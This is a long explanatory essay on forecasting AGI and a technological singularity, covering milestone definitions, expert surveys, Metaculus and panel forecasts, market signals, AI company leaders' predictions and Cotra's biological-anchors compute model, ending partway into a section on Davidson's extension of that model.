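# When AGI might arrive, whether it would precede a singularity, and the case for slowing it down

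## What are forecasters dating when they forecast AGI or a singularity?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, roughly the work someone could do at a computer. A technological singularity is a period of machine-driven change too fast for people to follow or predict. There is no settled test for either, but people have been predicting dates for both for decades. A forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone is called a timeline. Current timelines for AGI run from next year to well past the middle of the century. People who agree about AGI still disagree about whether a singularity would follow within months, within decades or at all. Some of those who expect both soon want companies and governments to slow development.

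This spread comes partly from real disagreement about AI and partly from people dating different things under one name. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, lists eight definitions related to AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of most economically valuable work. A group of psychologically minded researchers scores AI against a well-educated adult across ten mental domains, and in 2025 gave OpenAI's GPT-5 57 percent. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so a system could outperform every expert alive and still not qualify until the economy had changed that much. Agreeing on definitions would not end the argument, because Sarma and colleagues also find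 that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### The milestones, and what order they come in

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly avoids the term "AGI", using it only to refer loosely to a set of narrower milestones, each with its own test. The first five rows below come from that model, and the last two come from a large survey of AI researchers.

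| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | The AI stands above the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median colleague. |
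| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. |
| Superintelligence | The AI is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation is fully automatable. |

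The difference between the first two rows is "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An Automated Coder implements experiments quickly, but people still decide which ones to run. The tests also limit computing power, because a system could otherwise pass by using all the chips that the experiments need. An Automated Coder may use 5 percent of the company's computing power, and a Superhuman AI Researcher 1 percent for its research judgement. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI must be able to automate 95 percent of the remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

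"Twice the gap" has an exact meaning. The AI Futures Project asks at what percentile an AI would fall among researchers of the kind the company employs, and converts that percentile into standard deviations from the median, *s*. The Superintelligent AI Researcher is then the AI for which

*s*(AI) − *s*(best researcher) = 2 × [*s*(best researcher) − *s*(median researcher)].

Suppose the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, about one person in 740. The AI then has to be nine above the median, so that its lead over the best researcher is double that researcher's lead over the median. About one person in nine quintillion would reach that level. No population is that large, so the forecasters imagine sampling from parallel Earths. Their test for superintelligence applies the same doubling to professional work in general. The measure is strange, but it at least quantifies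 "much better."

The definitions partly determine the order of the milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also qualify as an Automated Coder, so it can arrive on the same day but not before. Superintelligence likewise cannot precede Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The definitions set no order between research ability and general ability. An AI could become a superintelligent researcher while still doing some of the work of lawyers or accountants badly, and the AI Futures Project describes its own conversion from one kind of ability to the other as very rough. The milestones could also arrive almost together if the AI researchers quickly built the more general systems.

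The two survey milestones are hard to place in any sequence because "every task" and "every occupation" include physical work. A superintelligence could exist on a server for years before anyone built enough good robots to lay bricks more cheaply than bricklayers do. The survey's median dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, even though HLMI should logically bring full automation with it, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. An older survey used "HLMI" for machines that could do "most human professions" as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar. Sarma and colleagues at one point attach that older wording to the newer survey's results.

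Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and takeoff speed refers to how long this takes. Forecasters mostly measure progress along the way with two quantities, effective compute and time horizon. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, so an algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute. A time horizon is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. An AI with a four-hour horizon at 50 percent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

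### In the laboratory, in use, in society

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates for the same milestone. The first is when the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. The second is when it is deployed in widely used products and workflows. The third is when AI starts to transform society, with measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics. Computer scientists usually forecast the capability, while economists usually forecast the transformation. So a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right.

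It is unclear how far apart the dates fall. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. Software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But signing up for a chatbot is easier than reorganising a factory around a new source of power, so the comparison is better evidence of how quickly people gain access to a technology than of how quickly it transforms industry. Sarma and colleagues also raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable AI would help with its own deployment, which no earlier technology could do. However, a company might keep its strongest system in-house for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons, which would widen the gap.

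The first five milestones in the table all concern capabilities, and someone could reach any of them without the public noticing. Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effects on the world. Sarma and colleagues treat full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, but the survey's word is "automatable", which describes what machines could do, whether or not employers have used them to do it.

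People worried about catastrophe often care about a different date. The newsletter thezvi, in a November 2026 post on AI timelines, lists several, including the time until AI has taken over AI research without human involvement and the time until a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point could come before AI visibly transforms society, or even before it is widely deployed. Someone deciding when safeguards must be ready therefore needs the capability date or the point of no return, although watching the labour market may be enough for someone planning school curricula.

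### Three things people call the singularity

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) sorted later versions of the idea into three schools. Whether AGI comes before the singularity depends on which school's definition one uses.

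In *The Six Epochs*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and matters so much, that human life is never the same again. He reasons from a rate of progress that doubles every decade. If the first decade of this century runs at twice the rate of the year 2000, the next at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times, the century holds about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate. These rates are still finite, and an exponential curve never turns vertical. Where it seems to shoot up depends on the scale of the graph, so dating this kind of singularity requires a judgement about when people can no longer keep up.

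Kurzweil's later book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, ties the singularity more specifically to the merging of human brains with AI. He predicts that AGI will come first, with human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity around 2045. That order could turn out to be wrong, because the idea of ever-faster change doesn't require a machine that matches people at most cognitive work.

The second meaning is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge calls the singularity the point where "our models must be discarded" and treats superhuman intelligence as its essence. He describes four routes to such intelligence: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain.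 On the first route, AGI comes first more or less by definition, since a machine that exceeds people at everything also matches them, and Vinge expected superhuman machines to follow soon after human-level ones. On the other three, a singularity might happen without AGI.

How much we can predict about the future after superhuman intelligence is open to argument. The strong claim, as Yudkowsky lays it out, is that predicting where the chess computer Deep Blue will move requires playing at Deep Blue's level, so the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. But a spectator who can't guess a single move can still guess who will win, so being unable to predict the details of the future doesn't mean we can predict nothing about it.

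The third meaning is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at an increasing pace. The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) that a machine far better than any person at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines. Good's machine is well past AGI before the explosion starts, so in his account AGI comes first by definition.

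Present-day forecasters have changed the expected order of AGI and the intelligence explosion. In the AI Futures Project's model, the explosion begins with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which only has to be good at AI research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the milestone closest to a demanding notion of AGI, arrives during the explosion. If the model is right about the trigger, AGI is one of the explosion's products and would come too late to warn that it was about to start.

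Yudkowsky pointed out that the moderate versions of the three ideas support one another, while the strong versions contradict one another. Someone who extends today's smooth curves past smarter-than-human AI to 2099 has to deny both that such AI makes the future unpredictable and that it would bend the curves upward. A date that one school gives for "the singularity" is therefore not evidence of when the event another school means by it would happen.

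### Reading a forecast

A serious timeline is a probability distribution, and a single year is only a summary of one. The figures below are invented.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 10% | 15% |
| 2029 | 15% | 30% |
| 2030 | 10% | 40% |
| 2031 | 7% | 47% |
| 2032 | 5% | 52% |
| 2033–2042 | 23% | 75% |
| 2043–2062 | 15% | 90% |
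| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

This forecaster's most likely single year for AGI, which statisticians call the mode, is 2029, yet the forecaster gives a 70 percent chance that 2029 will end without AGI. The median, the year by which the chance passes one half, is 2032. The median is later than the mode because AGI cannot arrive in the past, but it could be delayed for decades. Each late year is improbable, but there are enough of them to make their combined probability large. Statisticians call a distribution with this shape right-skewed. An average year would be a misleading summary because the forecast includes some chance that AGI never arrives, and that outcome has no date to include in the average.

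The skew shows in the 80 percent interval, which leaves out a tenth of the probability at each end and here runs from 2028 to 2062. Real forecasts can be more lopsided. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put his median for an Automated Coder at mid-2032, with a 10 percent chance by mid-2027 and a 90 percent chance by 2085, so the interval began five years before the median and ended more than fifty years after it. That was his overall judgement. The model with his own settings had given late 2030, and he chose a later date because the model might contain mistakes and had left out possible shortages of training data. It therefore matters whether a quoted year is a model's output or the forecaster's own view.

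A scenario can also depict events earlier than a forecaster's median date for them. The project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes an intelligence explosion in 2027. At the time, Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder, an early step in that scenario, was 2030, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2028.

Many AI timelines also depend on an assumption that is easy to miss. They give a conditional probability, which is the chance of one thing given another. In November 2026, as thezvi reports, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose another invented forecaster gives that milestone a 60 percent chance in 2027 if nobody slows development and 10 percent if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 30 percent likely. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.6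 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45 percent. This forecaster can say both that the milestone is likely in 2027 without a slowdown and that it probably won't arrive that year. If a slowdown did happen and the milestone didn't arrive in 2027, that wouldn't show the conditional forecast was wrong, because its condition wasn't met.

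## When do researchers, forecasters and company leaders expect AGI?

The heads of the leading AI companies mostly say AGI is a few years away. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected it around 2032. AI researchers surveyed at the end of 2024 gave 2042 for a more demanding milestone. In spring 2026, a panel of experts gave 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century.

These groups are predicting different events, and they all answered before November 2026. That month, several prominent people in AI safety became much more alarmed, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said he now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

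### Four surveys of AI researchers

The best-known dates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. AI Impacts asks people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible. HLMI is reached when machines outdo human workers at every task. Respondents must assume that science continues without major disruption. It is unclear whether a deliberate slowdown would count as a disruption, so some respondents may have allowed for one and others not.

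| Survey | Researchers | HLMI: 50% chance by | Every occupation automatable: 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2116 (median answer, not an aggregate) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The numbers of researchers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents the latest round. The 2024 dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), published by Portfolio, a Hungarian news outlet. The 2022 round has two dates because Grace first reported 2059 in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), but Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues measured a 13-year shift from 2060 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round.

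In 2016 the researchers thought HLMI was 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 they thought it was 18 years away. Most of that change came between 2022 and 2023. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which came out between those two rounds. The questions stayed nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), but AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, so part of the 13-year shift could reflect a different group of people. The further five-year shift between 2023 and 2024 is easier to interpret because both rounds drew on the same six venues, although the response rate fell from 15 to 10 percent.

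AI Impacts published the 2024 round in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. The respondents had not seen the coding agents that changed many programmers' minds in December 2025. The 2042 date is good evidence of what researchers thought in December 2024, but quoting it as current expert opinion is a mistake.

The aggregate date also depends on how the answers are combined. Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which HLMI has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. The analysts fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then average the curves and find the year at which the average reaches 50 percent. According to *AI Impacts Survey*, in the newsletter thezvi, the 2047 date is based on 1,714 answers. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90, 30 and 30 percent. The average is 50 percent, so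 the aggregate date is 2040, even though two of the three think HLMI will probably come later.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 expected a 50 percent chance of full automation of labour within 100 years, or by 2116. The 2023 aggregate forecast is also 2116, but the match doesn't show that researchers' views stayed the same. The 2016 date is the median answer, while the 2023 date comes from averaging respondents' probability curves, which gives more weight to people who expect the milestone centuries from now. Tom Adamczewski's report for AI Impacts (2024) discusses how to analyse these forecasts.

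The single year also doesn't show how widely the forecast is spread. The 2023 curve reaches 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent in 2047, so researchers as a group were giving a real chance to dates that many people would have considered extreme.

### How the question changes the answer

The survey's wording matters at least as much for its forecast dates as for its questions about human extinction, which critics have often targeted, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts has measured the effect on the dates.

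The survey assigns versions of its questions at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Some respondents name the years in which the chance of a milestone will reach given probabilities, while others give the probability that it will have arrived after a given number of years. People who supply years give earlier dates than people who supply probabilities, although someone with a settled view could answer either question from the same probability curve. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of such framing at 10 to 15 years. My guess is that people are reluctant to assign a high probability to something so strange happening within ten years, while people asked for a year name one within a normal planning horizon. The 2047 estimate pools both groups, so it is partly an average across the two question formats.

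Asking about occupations rather than tasks has a far larger effect. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* bases the 2116 date on 774 answers from a smaller group, who were asked when every occupation would be fully automatable. HLMI should logically bring full automation with it, yet the date for jobs was 69 years later than the date for tasks. In the 2024 round, the gap was still 56 years.

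The questions were assigned at random, so respondents asked about jobs were probably no more sceptical than those asked about tasks, and the question itself must have produced most of the gap. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey don't know why the gap is so large, but think that differences in definition and wording explain part of it. Respondents asked about occupations also considered particular jobs, including that of AI researcher. Thinking about a surgeon or a lorry driver brings to mind all the awkward parts of the work, which are easy to overlook when thinking about "every task" in the abstract. If that's right, the later date, given for jobs, is the more carefully considered one. But people may also give a later date because they find it hard to imagine a society where no job needs a person.

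Most people quote only the HLMI date, which is hard to justify. Grace herself described the 2022 headline figure as biased because it left out the answers about occupations. An estimate combining both groups' curves from 2023 would fall between 2047 and 2116. There is no good reason to think that either date is what researchers "really" believe, and many of them probably had no firm belief until somebody asked.

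### Who answers, and who doesn't

Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had a response rate of 15 percent, low enough that its results could be heavily biased. One reader commented that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by writing to each author individually, keeping the invitation vague and paying people to take part. In its FAQ, it points out that another large survey of AI researchers recruited in a similar way and got a response rate of only 4 percent.

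The best evidence against the objection is that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of human extinction or similar disempowerment as everyone else, 5 percent. A few worried enthusiasts are therefore unlikely to have produced the risk figure. But this comparison doesn't show whether people who expect AGI soon were more likely to respond, which would bias the predicted dates.

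AI Impacts' information about non-respondents suggests, if anything, that its dates are too late. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia responded at only 84 percent of the usual rate, and those who responded expected HLMI earlier than other respondents did. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. If these researchers have the shortest timelines, as the company statements below suggest, having too few of them makes the survey's date later. But they also have the strongest financial interest in AI, so a survey with more of them wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

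A much smaller poll shows how much results can change with a less demanding definition of AGI and a later survey date. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research, as the Romanian site Playtech reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. By that definition, 22.3 percent said AGI already exists, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five. In total, about two thirds said AGI already exists or will by 2031.

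Of the same respondents, 52.4 percent thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4 percent were confident that current methods were enough. Given the dates they gave, some of them must either expect a breakthrough very soon or have had different ideas of AGI in mind when answering the two questions. The poll had 103 respondents and there is no clear way of knowing who declined, so it can't show that researchers as a whole now expect AGI by 2031. It does suggest that asking about "a wide range" of tasks produces very different answers from asking about "every task".

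### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Researchers who build AI may have no special skill at predicting it. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore puts new questions each month to a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments). It asked them about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*.

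It counts AI as AGI only if the AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047.

It would be wrong to say that these experts think AGI is as likely as not by 2050. That date already assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and they gave a 20 percent chance that it won't. The overall chance by a given year *t* is

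P(AGI by *t*) = 0.8 × P(AGI by *t*, given that it arrives before 2100).

For 2050 this gives 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent in the year when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, since 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. How much later than 2050 that unconditional median falls depends on the shape of the distribution. If the conditional chance rose steadily from 50 percent in 2050 to a hypothetical 75 percent in 2070, the median would be 2060. The calculation is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts.

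The panel's date is surprisingly late. HLMI includes physical work, so it ought to be harder to reach than AI that only has to excel at non-physical occupations. Yet the AI Impacts respondents, answering in 2024, put HLMI at 2042, eight years before even the panel's conditional date for the apparently easier target. The definitions differ, since outperforming the 90th percentile of professionals is harder than outperforming a typical worker, but it is hard to explain the gap by definitions alone. Economists and forecasters may be more sceptical than AI researchers, or the panel's questions may have led people to think more carefully about obstacles. In the same wave, the institute asked what might block AGI by 2040, so the panelists presumably allowed for a slowdown in their dates.

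If a panel decides whether AGI has arrived, nobody has to write a test in 2026 that will still make sense in 2050, and companies have no fixed test to train their models to pass. But panelists then have to predict their colleagues' future opinions as well as the technology, which has already caused confusion. In *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI doing years of research in days or weeks, and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. A reader objected that the institute had misreported the answers, because the experts had been asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario. Someone who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will pick "rapid" in 2030 is also certain that most of the panel won't. Both kinds of number look the same on a chart, so readers need the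 exact question to interpret it.

### Metaculus and Samotsvety

Metaculus collects forecasts from anyone and publishes a combined estimate that changes as people update their forecasts. Its two well-known questions on AGI both define it by a list of tests that a single system must pass.

The question on "weakly general" AI requires a system to pass a conversational Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, and a test of commonsense reasoning about ambiguous pronouns. The system must also score well on the math section of an American college entrance exam and be able to learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The question on the "first general AI system" has stricter criteria. Its Turing test lasts two hours, and the judges actively try to expose the machine and can send images and audio as well as text. The system must also score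 highly on a broad exam of academic knowledge, solve interview-level programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions.

In late July 2026, the combined estimate was August 2028 for the weak question, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the strong one, from about 1,900. Both estimates allow for a possible slowdown. Passing either set of tests is not the same as being able to do most cognitive work. A system could pass every test on the weak list and still be unable to run a small business for a month. Another could do nearly all office work but fail the strong question because it wasn't connected to a robot with good enough hands. The strong date is therefore only a rough date for AGI, and it isn't obvious whether it is too early or too late.

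Sarma and colleagues report that estimates on questions like these have fallen from about 50 years to about five, counting from 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. But they haven't fallen steadily. OpenAI's reasoning models shortened many people's timelines in late 2024 and early 2025, but timelines then lengthened. By March 2026, according to ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026), the forecast date for strong AGI had slipped to about November 2033, and by July it had moved a year earlier.

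Some of this movement seems to follow whatever product people have just tried. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the latest swing in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later, after the release of better coding agents, above all Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Yet an index that combines about 40 AI benchmarks had been climbing all along, and Wiblin argues that even on the most pessimistic reading, AI was advancing as fast as ever in late 2025. If so, the people who lengthened their timelines that autumn were reacting more to disappointment than to slower progress. Those who shortened them in December may have overreacted too, although they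 had at least learned that the agents worked on real projects.

Metaculus also lets its forecasters see the combined estimate, which newcomers can anchor on, so the forecasts are not fully independent. Forecasters choose which questions to answer, and people interested enough in AGI to forecast it may expect it sooner than people who aren't.

Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong records, avoids the problem of open membership but has too few members to average out shared assumptions. In January 2023 it published a forecast that gave AGI a 10 percent chance by 2026 and 50 percent by 2041. ABC Money dates the same figures to January 2026, probably by mistake. A forecast made then would be rather odd, because it would put up to 10 percent on the current year and only another 40 percentage points on the next fifteen. The figures are therefore better evidence of what good forecasters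 thought around the time ChatGPT appeared than of what they think now.

### What markets can and cannot reveal

Surveys cost respondents nothing if they are wrong. Investors lose money, so some economists look for beliefs about AGI in prices, and interest rates are the most natural place to start. In the standard economic model of saving, the long-run real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is approximately

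*r* = *ρ* + *θg*,

where *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is the growth rate of consumption that they expect, and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With *ρ* at 1 percent, *θ* at 1 and growth at 2 percent, the rate is 3 percent. If everyone became convinced that AGI would soon raise growth to 20 percent a year, it would go to 21 percent. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save today, and anyone who wants to borrow from them has to pay more. Fear of catastrophe has the same effect, since there's no point in saving for a future that one doesn't expect to see.

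Low long-term rates are therefore evidence that the people with most of the world's savings don't expect either explosive growth or disaster soon. Those people may be wrong, since bond traders have no special knowledge of AI, and the few people who do have it don't control enough money to move the market for government debt. High rates would be even harder to interpret, because they could result from hope or fear about AGI, from heavier government borrowing, or from companies borrowing to build data centres whether or not anyone expects AGI. It would also be impossible to tell from a rate alone whether investors expected AGI in 2035 or a smaller productivity boom in 2030.

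Investment in AI is a more direct bet on AGI, but someone who thinks AGI is decades away could make the same investment. Wiblin puts the large technology companies' capital spending on AI in 2026 at about $600 billion, and estimates that the data centres have to bring in roughly as much revenue every year for investors to earn a good return. The rental price of the Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, rose 50 percent between December 2025 and July 2026, when old chips normally get cheaper, which is good evidence that customers want more AI than the companies can supply. Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic alone to reach combined annualised revenue of more than $200 billion by the end of 2026, and he thinks the industry could become profitable without superintelligence if current trends lasted another couple of years.

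Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on whether something will happen, work much better for forecasting next month's election than for forecasting when AGI will arrive. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI exists by 2040 and a trader thinks the chance is 50 percent. If the trader could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere, the contract is worth only 0.5 ÷ 1.04¹⁴ today, or about 29 cents, unless the platform pays interest on the money it holds. Someone could misread that price as a 29 percent chance. Traders who expect AGI to end in catastrophe, or to make money much less important, have even less reason to buy. The price of a long-dated contract therefore depends on traders' beliefs about AGI, what a dollar will be worth afterwards, and how the platform will interpret its own definition.

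### Company leaders and their staff

The shortest timelines come from people who run AI companies. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that some credible forecasters, including the heads of the top AI labs, expected AGI within one to four years. ABC Money reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted AGI was likely by 2026 or 2027, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said it was "probably 3–5 years away".

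Amodei and Hassabis differ partly because they use different definitions. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he described in 2024 as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and able to work by itself on tasks lasting days or weeks. Hassabis usually means a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, including coming up with important new scientific ideas. An AI could meet Amodei's definition but lack an ability that Hassabis's requires.

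Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". The statement gives no date, though people often cite it as a short timeline. A company can know how to build something and still need years to get the chips and do the engineering. OpenAI's charter also defines AGI in economic terms, so Altman's AGI needn't have every human ability.

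Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The website AI Forecast Ledger marks that prediction as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

All four men have incentives to say that AGI is close. They need to raise enormous sums from investors and hire researchers who could work elsewhere, and both are easier if people expect their product to do most of the world's work soon rather than be somewhat better next year. They also see models months before the public does, which helps them forecast the next year or two but helps much less with the next ten. Their incentives don't show that they're wrong, but an outsider can't easily separate what they have seen from what they would like investors to believe.

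Short timelines are also common among Anthropic's wider staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026), published by Anthropic, compared the company's staff with American adults. Ninety-one percent of staff, but only 39 percent of the public, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A system could make such a discovery in one science and still be poor at most other work, so it wouldn't necessarily be AGI. The question about respondents' own jobs is a closer measure of when they expect AGI. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers.

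Anthropic's employees chose to join a company whose leaders expect powerful AI soon, and many would profit if it arrived, so we should expect some gap even if they have no special knowledge. But their experience with AI also differs. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of the staff and 26 percent of the public said that a task AI is well suited to takes them a quarter of the usual time or less. Much of the work at an AI company is programming, which is probably what current AI does best. An engineer there may be right about when AI will be able to do that job but too optimistic about when it will be able to do a nurse's or a judge's.

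## Can the date of AGI be estimated from computing power?

The dates so far come from asking people what they expect or from watching where they put their money. Some forecasters start instead from the amount of computation used to train an AI system. They estimate how much AGI would require and how fast the affordable amount is growing, then work out when the required amount will become affordable. Computation is easy to count in arithmetic operations, and its growth has been fairly steady. But nobody knows how much AGI requires, because nobody has trained one.

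### From Moravec's retina to Cotra's anchors

The usual way to estimate how much computing power AGI needs is to look at the human brain, which at least proves that general intelligence is possible. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina. Programs that detected edges and motion about as well as a retina needed roughly a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he concluded that a computer would need about 10¹⁴ instructions per second to match a person. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. They did, but the speed alone didn't make them intelligent. Moravec had estimated only the speed needed to run a mind, whereas modern AI systems have to learn first, which takes far more computation than answering a question afterwards.

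In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, when human-level AI would arrive (Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors*). Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s, although she had asked readers not to share only the key graphs because the report might contain errors.

Cotra estimated the year when somebody could afford to train a single model capable of transforming the economy, which may be earlier than the year when somebody trains one. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, and she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does.

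She used several methods to estimate the computation that "trained" the human brain, and called them biological anchors. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* and assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Typical requirement, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
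| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

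The evolution anchor assumes about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each computing about as fast as a nematode worm. Cotra first estimated the lifetime anchor at about 10²⁷ operations. She thought this was far too low, partly because engineered things are usually less efficient than natural ones, and raised it tenfold.

The three horizon anchors carry 65 percent of the weight, and they come from a product:

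training computation = *F* × *H* × *D*.

Here *F* is the number of operations the model performs to process one second's worth of human experience, which Cotra set close to the brain's rate. *D* is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). *H* is the effective horizon length, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. This is very short for a model predicting the next word, but might be years for one learning to run a company. Cotra considered *H* the largest uncertainty in the estimate, and her range for it ran from one second to a billion seconds.

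She then projected what a developer could afford. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. For each year *t*, the forecast adds up the anchors:

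P(affordable by *t*) = Σ *wᵢ* × P(requirement under anchor *i* is at most what a developer can afford in *t*),

where *wᵢ* is the weight of anchor *i*. This gave about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The calculated median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought that the early probabilities were too high, because the model left out obstacles such as regulation, and that the late ones were too low, because researchers would eventually find other routes.

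### A worked example

In 2023 Tom Davidson published an extension of Cotra's model for Open Philanthropy, mainly to study how fast takeoff would be. He wrote the affordable amount as

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent.

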